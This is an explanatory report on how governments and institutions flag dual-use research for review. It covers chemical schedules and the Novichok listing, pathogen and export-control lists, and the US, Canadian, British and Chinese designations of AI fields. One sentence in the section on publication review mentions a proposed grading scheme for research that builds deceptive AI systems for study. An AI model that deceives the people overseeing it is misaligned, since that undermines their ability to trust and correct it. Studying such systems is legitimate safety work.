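# Reviewing dual-use AI research: watch lists, catch-all clauses and named-field designations

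## What it means to flag a research area for review

Most scientists can pick a question, run an experiment and publish the result without asking anyone whether it is dangerous. But a laboratory that plans to make a virus spread more easily, or a firm that wants to ship certain chemicals abroad, may have to submit its plans to someone who can set conditions or refuse. Governments, universities, funders and journals built these checks mainly for weapons-related technology and the life sciences. Some researchers now want to extend them to artificial intelligence. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, rewrite the life-science criteria for language models, the systems behind chatbots. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends drawing lessons from biosecurity on access, publication and research culture.

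Such work is commonly called dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. In arms control and export control, "dual-use" has a narrower meaning and refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) explain in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that, in debates about technology and society, the term means anything with a good main purpose and a possible harmful one. The harmful uses can therefore include cybercrime and political influence operations as well as military uses.

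Read literally, the broad meaning of dual-use covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody blames the manufacturer. They propose requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Oversight policies similarly single out a small part of dual-use research for special review, which they call dual-use research of concern. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) describes this as peaceful research that people could easily misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". In the best-known case, two teams reported in 2012 that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals through the air. The work could have been both necessary for public health, as the teams argued, and an unprecedented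 risk taken for the sake of knowledge, as critics argued.

### Why AI research is a hard case

A flu strain that spreads better poses a fairly specific danger, but an AI method usually doesn't, so a reviewer who reads a plan for a better training method has no particular harm to look for. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe language models as a generalist technology whose outputs span many settings, and Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment showing that the kind of AI software used for drug discovery could also design new toxic molecules.

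Data, algorithms and finished models are also easier to spread than a pathogen, which has to be physically shipped. They are files that can be copied almost for free, and no later decision can recall the copies. In *Double-edged tech*, the Centre for Future Generations contrasts them with computer chips, which officials can at least trace. It also points out that the main export control regimes exclude software that is "generally available to the public", so releasing a program can exempt it from those controls.

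Much AI research also takes place in companies, and when a company pays for its own research, no funder can enforce review by withholding money. American oversight of dual-use biology has relied on federal funding. The policies that the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes applied to research with federal money or at institutions that receive it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) finds the same limit in many earlier frameworks, which left much of the private sector under voluntary commitments only. What companies do voluntarily varies a good deal, and small and medium-sized ones told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

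Cars and machetes are also easy to misuse, and nobody reviews research on cars for that reason, but Boulanin and colleagues give three reasons to treat AI differently. AI lowers the skill that a sophisticated attack requires, lets a few people work at a much larger scale, and may open up new ways of doing harm. These reasons support reviewing some AI research but don't help much in deciding which research to review.

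### Four questions to ask of any regime

Review regimes differ greatly in their paperwork, but any of them can be analyzed by asking what triggers review, who decides, what follows from the decision, and how the trigger changes when the science does.

The review trigger is the test for whether anyone must look at a project or transfer. It can be as simple as whether a named bacterium is involved.

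Researchers know their own projects best, but *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that they should not decide alone, because biases and gaps in their knowledge make them prone to mistakes when weighing risks and benefits. The paper proposes that they share the responsibility with another body that can analyze the project more impartially. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons, and notes that the National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of basic research, has run many oversight regimes itself.

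Flagging a research area can lead to anything from monitoring to a ban, with conditions (such as a safety plan) and licences in between. One regime can use several of these at once. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, bars federal money for one class of experiments, sends a wider class to outside reviewers, and in most cases only monitors in silico research, which is done purely by computation.

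How often a list is revised matters more the faster a field moves. Memorial University's *STRA and NRO*, a guide for Canadian researchers, says only that the government will update its lists "regularly", while the American policy sets a review at least every four years. Four years is longer than ChatGPT had been public when that policy came out.

### Four kinds of trigger

A control list is a legally binding list of items whose handling or export the law restricts. In research, the items are chemicals, pathogens, equipment or software. The lease for a flat may contain a similar list of objects that the tenant must not keep, such as gas heaters and candles.

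A named-field designation is an official statement that a whole field or subfield of research is sensitive, from minor work to major work. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive technology research areas* (2023) is one example, and it deliberately includes technologies at various stages of development.

Another clause may forbid the tenant to store anything that she knows someone will use in a crime, whatever the thing is. This is a catch-all clause, a rule that covers unlisted items when their intended or known use is forbidden. How much it demands of the tenant depends on the knowledge standard, which is what a person must know, suspect or have been told before the clause binds them. A tenant who must act on suspicion has a far heavier duty than one who need act only on certainty. The chemical and biological weapons treaties contain a similar rule, the general purpose criterion, which defines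 a weapon by its purpose rather than by what it is. But Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects that focusing on what researchers were trying to do overlooks the harms that arise later, as other people circulate and repurpose the work.

An outcome-based category describes a result to avoid, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, whatever the material or method. A lease may do the same by ruling out any noise that the neighbours can hear after eleven, whether it comes from a drum kit or a washing machine.

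A watch list names items or areas to monitor without restricting them, though it can look identical to a control list. Canada has two similar lists with different effects. In February 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) released a Sensitive Technology List of eleven broad areas, under much the same headings as its list of research areas. According to the University of Waterloo's *Sensitive Technology List (STL)* page, researchers should still consult the list of research areas for grant applications under the government's research security policy. For grant applicants, the newer list therefore works as a watch list, though it will inform later versions of the other. The list of research areas does have consequences. According to Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships*, teams working on a named topic lose access to federal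 funding if they have an ongoing affiliation with one of the listed organisations, which are in China, Iran and Russia.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Every trigger produces missed cases, where it fails to flag dangerous work, and false alarms, where it flags harmless work. In a lease, a missed case might be a charcoal grill left off the list of forbidden objects, and a false alarm might be a lamp that needs the landlord's consent.

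Some invented numbers show how the two are connected. Suppose a country funds 10,000 projects in a year, of which 20 are truly dangerous. Officials start with a narrow trigger and then widen it:

| Trigger | Projects flagged | Dangerous projects among them | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 8 | 12 | 92 |
| Wide | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 984 |

The wider trigger catches eight more dangerous projects but causes 892 more needless reviews. A trigger detects only a sign of danger, such as the name of a pathogen or the stated aim of a project, and harmless projects often have the same sign. Lowering the threshold flags more projects of both kinds, but most of the additional ones are harmless because harmless projects vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Raising it flags fewer of both. The only way to reduce both missed dangerous projects and needless reviews is to find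 a sign that better separates the two groups, and the disagreement over triggers is largely about which sign that is.

How broadly to flag research depends on how much harm a missed case or a false alarm would do. A missed case could mean an epidemic, so if a false alarm leads only to a form and a few weeks' delay, a great many false alarms are acceptable. Fewer are acceptable if flagging leads to a ban. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that suppressing dual-use capabilities broadly could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the new American rules will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

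False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases, because people complain when their harmless work is held up, but nobody looks at work that the trigger passed over. The remedy is to sample the unflagged projects, and the U.S. government policy allows its outside reviewers to audit up to 25% of researchers' negative answers each year. In the invented example with the narrow trigger, a random quarter of the 9,900 unflagged projects would contain, on average, three of the twelve missed cases, though the auditors would still have to recognise them.

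Flagging a dangerous project does not guarantee that anyone stops it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also lists, among the weaknesses of safeguards, that human review may become perfunctory. A committee with a thousand files will probably read each one less closely than a committee with a hundred, so some of the benefit of the wide trigger may be lost during review.

### Reviewing a project, a publication, an export or a field

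The word "review" covers at least four activities, which happen at different moments and rest on different powers.

A funder or university usually conducts project review, either before the work starts or while it is under way. Only this kind of review can prevent a dangerous result from being produced, but its reviewers also have the least information because, as WHO concedes, the eventual uses of curiosity-driven research are hard to anticipate.

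By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the result exists and the reviewers can see it. This was true of the bird flu papers, whose publication was restricted for only a few months. Journal review depends mostly on the goodwill of editors. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) says that many journals assess dual-use risk voluntarily and unevenly, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks against the benefits. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that checks on AI research belong early in the process because AI is so difficult to govern. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes a single scale for both funding and conference submission. Scientists who build deceptive AI systems for study would grade their own work when they submit it to a conference, and funders would require extra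 review from level 3 upwards. The paper notes that the scheme depends on different evaluators giving the same work the same grade.

Export review considers where something is going, not whether a project is wise. The National Academies explain that US export controls cover certain physical items and the unpublished technical data that go with them, and that a transfer to a foreign scientist can count as an export even if that scientist works in an American laboratory. Exchanges among US citizens inside the country fall outside the rules, so the law may treat two colleagues in the same laboratory differently when they receive the same file.

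In the strict sense, flagging a research area means that officials or experts consider whether a whole field, such as quantum computing or a branch of AI, deserves special attention, and designate it if they decide it does. They do not assess individual projects. The designation affects researchers only when someone ties it to grants, manuscripts or shipments.

### The main positions

People who design or criticise these systems hold roughly six positions, and most working regimes borrow from several. Some would name items, so that a laboratory or an exporter can look at a list and know where it stands. Others would name fields, because the dangerous item of five years from now is not yet on any list. A third group prefers general clauses about purpose and use, which need no updating when a new substance or program appears. A fourth would judge outcomes, whatever the material or method. A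 fifth doubts that any written trigger can keep up, and would have standing expert bodies of scientists watch the field continuously and advise as things change. A sixth would leave basic research alone. This group can cite a 1982 report of the US academies, summarised by the National Academies, which found that for the largest share of university research the benefits of openness outweighed any near-term military gain to the Soviet Union. It can also cite the 1985 presidential directive that made formal classification the means of control wherever national security requires control of federally funded basic research. Even the 1982 committee, however, left a small "gray area" between open and secret work, where it thought some lighter restrictions might be appropriate. The Reagan administration did not introduce any.

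## The case for lists of named chemicals, pathogens and goods

People who favour lists argue that naming items makes the rules easier to follow. A researcher ordering a toxin, a firm shipping a machine tool and a customs officer opening a crate can all check the same document before acting. If the list is clear, they will reach the same answer without having to guess anyone else's intentions. Lists also simplify enforcement, since a prosecutor has to prove what was in the crate but not what the sender intended.

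Items not on the list stay unrestricted, so only the few people who handle listed items face review. Even for listed goods, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) exempts from export controls on technology any information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

### The chemical schedules

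The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members that took effect in 1997, has some of the most developed lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty, whose *Annex on Chemicals* sorts chemicals into three schedules, mainly by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 chemicals have few or no known uses other than as weapons, while those on Schedules 2 and 3 have considerable peaceful uses, according to Costanzi and Koblentz's *Updating the CWC* (2020). Under the annex's criteria, a chemical's past development, production, stockpiling or use as a weapon counts towards a place on Schedule 1, as does a structure closely resembling that of a chemical already there. Each schedule covers both poisons and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them.

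| Tier | What belongs there | Yearly amount above which a site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin | Almost any, but laboratories making under 100 grams in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some peaceful use, mostly in smaller quantities | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
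| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas and now a raw material for plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", roughly any distinct carbon compound | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Schedule 1 brings the heaviest duties. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state may run one small production facility, one other facility for protective purposes, and one or more for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must describe a new facility in detail at least 180 days before operations begin, and report every year on what the facility did and what it plans to do. It must also notify the OPCW of transfers to other member states and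 admit inspectors. The duties for Schedule 3 are lighter. For example, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a British site must declare in advance any plan to make more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in the coming year.

Plants that make no scheduled chemicals can still face inspection because, according to earlier guidance from the UK government (2016), they are versatile and could switch to making something else. The fourth tier therefore partly protects against gaps in the schedules, since a large factory cannot escape inspectors by turning to an unlisted poison, but it does not cover a small laboratory that makes enough poison to kill one person.

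The schedules determine where inspectors look, but the treaty's ban also covers unlisted poisons through its general purpose criterion. The drafters wrote in the annex that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

### Pathogens and laboratory equipment

The Australia Group is an informal group of exporting countries that began meeting in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and obtained some of the materials through ordinary trade. Its members agree on common control lists for chemical precursors, equipment for chemical plants, biological equipment, pathogens and toxins that harm people or animals, and pathogens that harm plants. The lists cover equipment because a fermenter that grows cells for a vaccine could also grow anthrax. Membership creates no legal duty by itself, but each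 country writes the lists into its own export law. Exporters then need a licence for listed items, which officials may well grant.

The United States also restricts pathogens inside the country, so its rules, unlike the Australia Group's lists, apply to scientists who never send anything abroad. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the health and agriculture departments to keep lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, which include the bacterium that causes anthrax and the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release, and its staff must pass an FBI security check. In choosing agents, health officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist.

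### How an export-control entry is built

A virus is fairly easy to list by name, but listing a computer or a machine tool by brand name would be useless, since the list wouldn't cover the next model. Export lists therefore describe such goods by measurable properties. The EU's list, Annex I of its dual-use regulation, divides goods into ten categories numbered 0 to 9, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Within each category, letters separate equipment (A), testing and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E), meaning technical know-how. Entry 3B501, for example, concerns equipment for making or testing electronics.

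The entry then sets technical thresholds, and the annex defines the units. For computers, one such unit is "adjusted peak performance", which is based on how fast a machine can add and multiply numbers of at least 64 bits. If an entry set the threshold at, say, 100 units, an exporter would need a licence for a machine rated at 110 but not for one rated at 90. Manufacturers can avoid the requirement by designing machines rated just below the threshold. As ordinary computers get faster, the threshold also covers more harmless ones unless someone raises it.

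Other rules in the annex prevent simple evasions. Secondhand goods are controlled as well as new ones. Putting a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product does not avoid the control if the component is the principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove it. Chemicals listed with a CAS number, a registry number that identifies a substance, are controlled by their structure, whatever name or number the seller uses.

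The OPCW publishes a handbook of names and numbers for the treaty's scheduled chemicals. The Madhya Pradesh government's *Reference Guidelines on Chemicals* reports that an update added more than 500 synonyms, along with the codes that customs services use to classify goods. Much of a list's practical value comes from this sort of clerical work.

### Who revises the lists, and how often

The Australia Group changes its lists by consensus, usually at a yearly plenary, and can also agree on changes between meetings. American officials can change the select agent list without the agreement of any other country. The 2002 act requires them to review the list at least every two years, and they can change it sooner. In November 2021 the health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, with immediate effect.

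The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that includes Russia, maintains lists of conventional arms and of dual-use goods such as electronics and sensors. A member proposes a change, government experts discuss it during the year, and the plenary, normally in December, adopts it only if no member objects. Each country then amends its own law. Consensus helps because governments are more likely to enforce controls they have accepted, and a control that other exporters ignore mostly shifts sales to them. But it also lets any member block a change.

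Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. Several EU countries responded with their own lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. An exporter could therefore get different answers in different countries. EU law lets a member state require licences for goods on another member's national list. The Commission published these lists together in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

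The Commission usually copies the decisions of the international groups into Annex I. It consults experts from every member state and then adopts an amendment. The European Parliament and the member governments have two months to object. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records six updates of the list between September 2021 and December 2025.

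The 2025 update departed from the usual practice. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission had sought a way to list items that one country had blocked but others supported. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted the update on 8 September and published it on 14 November, and it took effect the next day. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the new items included quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits. The Commission put them in a separate "500" series, with entries such as 3B501.

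The EU did much the same a year later. According to the software company AEB's *Check your material master*, the 2026 update, in force since 20 November 2026, extended the 500-series entries for electronics and chip-making equipment. The EU can therefore keep its own list current without Russia, but the new entries do not bind Wassenaar members outside the EU.

### How the Salisbury nerve agent reached Schedule 1

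The chemical schedules went unchanged for more than twenty years. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Nerve agents kill by blocking an enzyme that the nervous system needs. Britain accused Russia of the attack. Russia denied it and said it had never made such agents.

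The schedules did not list any Novichok as such. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, adds that in 2011 the OPCW's scientific advisers considered published claims about the agents and found nothing to confirm them.

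An OPCW team took samples in Britain, and on 12 April 2018 the organisation reported that its laboratories had confirmed the identity of the chemical. Guatemala had already asked, at a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council on 4 April, whether the attack might lead to a change in the schedules. On 2 May the director-general asked the scientific advisers for a review. Before they published it, Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. She fell ill within fifteen minutes and died nine days later. The advisers' report came out in early July, three days after she was poisoned, and recommended that states consider amending the schedules.

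Only a member state can formally propose an amendment. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of Novichoks. On 30 November Russia proposed five groups of its own, including carbamates, poisons unrelated to Novichoks that the United States had once studied as weapons. On 14 January 2019 the Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not oppose the decision. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

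Members then had 90 days to object. On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, which sent both to the yearly conference of all member states. Russia offered to merge the two texts, but the three sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the joint proposal, cites the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury and affirms the importance of updating the schedules to meet new threats. The director-general notified the members on 10 December, and the changes took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020.

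### Whether lists can keep up

The usual objection to lists is that they lag, and they did with the Novichoks. The Novichoks stayed off the schedules for a quarter of a century after the treaty opened for signature, and nobody proposed adding them until an attempted murder had made them widely known. The delay had practical effects. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the work on Novichoks began. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the demolition finished before the new entries took effect in June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under them.

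Defenders of lists reply that states can amend them quickly when they agree, and the dates partly support this. The Council recommended the joint proposal 90 days after receiving it. If no one had objected in the next 90 days, the change would have taken effect around October 2019, a year after the proposal. Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months. In 2025 the EU took less than six months to turn its members' agreement into law.

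That reply is true, but it leaves out the years when Western governments knew about the Novichoks and kept quiet, and the three years between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the EU finding a way round the veto. A faster amendment procedure would not have shortened either delay much. The governments that could have proposed listing the Novichoks thought that naming them was itself dangerous. Anyone listing secret or little-known hazards will face the same problem.

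Drafters can also try to anticipate new agents by writing broader entries. Russia's version of the two Novichok families covered only seven chemicals. The joint version let parts of the molecule vary so widely that Kelle reports an estimate of about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some variants. Critics said that some of these might not be very toxic and that other dangerous families were still missing. The second complaint proved justified in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of two entries but fell under neither. Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended in April that states add the missing Novichok families.

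Broad entries weaken the first argument for lists, that anyone can look an item up. Kelle observes that a chemist can usually tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, while an official without that training often cannot. Software could help, but someone would have to build tools that non-chemists can use, and states would have to agree to rely on them. When the conference adopted the joint proposal, the two chemicals given as examples had no CAS numbers for a customs officer to search.

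## The case for naming AI and other research fields as sensitive

Governments were slow to list the Novichoks, partly for fear of advertising them. Naming a whole field, such as machine learning, carries much less of that risk because nobody can learn to build a weapon from the field's name. Officials can also name a field years before anyone has made anything dangerous with it.

A control list describes specific items by features such as a formula, a speed or a set of parts, and a young field may not have produced such an item yet. By the time it has, people in many countries may know how to make it. Supporters of naming fields would therefore name the subject first and add the details later. Under the export provisions of the U.S. Code, a committee of advisers must identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years.

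A list of sensitive fields also gives reviewers at least a place to start. A university's security office may have three people to oversee several thousand grants and contracts, too many to read closely. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page describes a US Commerce Department unit that studies how mature a technology is, how far ahead the United States is, how the supply chain works and whether foreigners can get the technology elsewhere. No office could do that for every branch of science.

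Naming a field also warns researchers early enough for them to act. A professor who knows that her subject is sensitive can think about foreign partners, visiting students and data storage before she signs anything, which is far easier than undoing a collaboration in its third year. When the US government named one type of AI software in 2020, Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, sent its staff the definition so its programmers could check their own software against it. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* explains what the change meant for the laboratory.

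### The American search for emerging technologies

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires the president to lead a continuous search, across several departments, for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by other controls. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* traces the section to concerns about a companion bill on foreign investment, and says it largely wrote into law a procedure the Commerce Department had used since 2012.

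The search draws on public information, intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and the advice of outside experts, at least half of whom should have security clearance. Officials must let the public comment and must consider how advanced a technology is in other countries, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether controls would do much to stop it from spreading.

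Once officials have identified a technology, the Commerce Department decides how strictly to control it. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. It can make some exceptions, for example when a company sells a foreign customer the same finished product that it sells to everyone else, or when an American firm contributes to an industry standard.

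The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant international export control group. If the group hasn't added it within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US controls. This lets the United States act before other countries agree, but the law provides for reconsidering controls that the country imposes alone.

Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational" technologies, and it gave no guidance on telling them apart, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. The Commerce Department asked the public for help with the definitions, beginning with a 2018 notice that suggested a list of AI subfields. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticised the department for failing to produce the lists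 that the commission believed the law required, a complaint summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. The department has since moved faster by naming particular technologies as it finds them, without defining the two terms. This is practical, but it gives up some of the intended early warning, since a researcher learns that her work is sensitive only when an entry appears.

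### Software that finds objects in satellite pictures

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) added an AI entry on 6 January 2020, under the older 2012 procedure. The entry covered software for analysing geospatial imagery, meaning pictures and measurements of the earth's surface such as those satellites and drones collect. Its code was 0D521, where the D stands for software, as it does in the EU's list.

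The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI program widely used to recognise things in images. The software had to let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses on a screen as examples, and even out differences of scale, colour and rotation between them. It also had to train the network on these examples and then use it to find more such objects by matching their rotational patterns. For example, an analyst might mark fifty lorries in satellite photographs and have the program find the rest.

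Exporting such software required a licence for every country except Canada. The control took effect on the day it was published, and the bureau invited comments afterwards. Adding the Novichoks to the chemical schedules after the Salisbury attack took twenty months. The bureau could act much faster because no other country had to agree.

The control was quick to impose but temporary, because the bureau put the software in a class for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but fit no existing entry. Items stay in that class for a year, and the bureau can extend this twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to an international group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains why the bureau used both extensions. The United States had proposed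 the entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the pandemic stopped the group from formally convening in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. The third year ran out on 6 January 2023, by which time Russia was vetoing additions to the Wassenaar list.

A June 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still prints the full description of the software beside the 2023 date, when it drops out of the control list unless officials have renewed the entry or moved the software to another one. The table records no amendment after January 2022, and it still lists an epoxy, designed to hide components from X-ray imaging, whose date passed in November 2016. On the table's own terms, the software control has therefore lapsed, and most exporters of such software now need a licence only for embargoed countries or for forbidden users and uses. A researcher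 who missed the date could easily think the control still applied.

### A number for the most powerful models

The next AI entry used a threshold. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on AI chips and on the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold most of what a model has learned. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the weights are the part worth guarding because training a new set is expensive, while developers often publish a model's general design or others can work it out.

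The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do this. Officials wanted to control models with dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, but abilities are hard to measure, so they used the amount of training computation instead. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the bureau considered it a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

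The rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement, but companies with headquarters in the United States or in eighteen allies and partners could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. This exception did not cover countries under an arms embargo. The bureau did not restrict access through an ordinary online service, so a customer in Brazil could still use a model whose weights never left Texas.

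The bureau also exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones too, even if they passed 10^26. Controlling a model makes little sense when a stronger one is free to download. The threshold would also rise whenever someone released a stronger open model, without a committee decision. This is unusual for a list, and it addresses the problem of thresholds lagging behind ordinary technology. However, it also meant that one company could remove the controls on its competitors' models by releasing an open model.

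The rule also covered some weights made abroad, if the developer produced them with American-controlled chips. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, includes foreign-made versions of a covered model that had been further trained or compressed. Without that clause, a developer could have altered a model slightly and called it a new one.

The 2025 rule never bound anyone in practice. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement. AGORA now marks the rule as defunct. Neither of the two AI entries now has any practical force, though Section 1758 remains law and the chip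 controls that began in October 2022 never depended on the rule.

### Canada names the field and then checks the people

Canada's list of sensitive research areas is much broader than either American entry. One of its eleven headings is "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Technology", which it divides into AI chips, computer vision, data science and big data, digital twins (detailed virtual copies of physical things), machine learning, and natural language processing (which deals with human language). Together these cover most of what a computer science department does.

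The list is more manageable because it covers research that advances a technology and leaves out projects that merely use one that is already common. A biologist who sorts photographs of cells with off-the-shelf software isn't working in a sensitive area, but a colleague who develops a better method for sorting images probably is.

The other condition bars current affiliations with listed foreign organisations, as well as funding or in-kind support from them. The federal granting agencies and the Canada Foundation for Innovation have applied it since May 2024 under the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern. At its launch, the list had just over a hundred organisations that the government thought could endanger national security through their ties to a foreign military or security service. Researchers sign a statement that they have no ties to the listed organisations.

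The list of organisations lets applicants look up a name. Without it, they would have to judge whether a colleague's old university had links to an army, and two applicants might well reach different answers. The design pairs a loose description of the subject with a precise list of institutions, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Like other lists, though, this one will miss a military laboratory that changes its name or that Canadian officials have never heard of.

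The second test greatly reduces the number of projects the policy stops. If, hypothetically, 3,000 of 10,000 grant applications fell in a named area and 1% of those teams had a listed tie, the policy would stop 30 projects and require only a form from the other 2,970 teams. Because the policy is meant to protect research from certain partners, nobody assesses whether any of the 3,000 projects is a danger to the public. A Canadian team with no foreign ties could propose something alarming in machine learning and satisfy the policy completely.

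### Britain narrows its definition

The British government had to define AI for a different purpose, screening company acquisitions. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of seventeen sensitive sectors, including AI. A deal completed without approval is void, so a buyer who misreads a vague definition could lose the acquisition.

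The government's draft definition of AI, published for consultation in November 2020, covered roughly any technology that let software process outside data to analyse it or make decisions automatically. Companies complained that this would include huge numbers of ordinary businesses. A shop that used a program to predict how many umbrellas to order might have counted as an AI company.

In March 2021 the government kept a general definition of AI but limited mandatory notification to companies that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The rules took effect in that form in January 2022. In July 2025 the government opened another consultation on its sector definitions, including the one for AI.

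The government gave up less oversight by narrowing the definition than it might seem, because ministers can also call in deals outside the seventeen sectors, for up to five years after completion, if they suspect a risk to national security. Deals involving companies that fell out of the definition are not automatically notified, but they can still be reviewed. A regime without this power would have more reason to keep its definition wide.

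### China names techniques and services

China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence applies to know-how, including patents and technical services. The commerce and science ministries revised it on 28 August 2020 and added several AI entries to the licensed part. The new entries cover speech synthesis, speech recognition and other technology for talking to machines, automatic scoring of spoken language, automatic marking of exam papers, and services that use data analysis to recommend personalised content.

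Exporters of a restricted technology apply to their provincial commerce department, which reviews both the technology and the trade. They may not enter into substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer until it approves, so control starts well before anything crosses a border.

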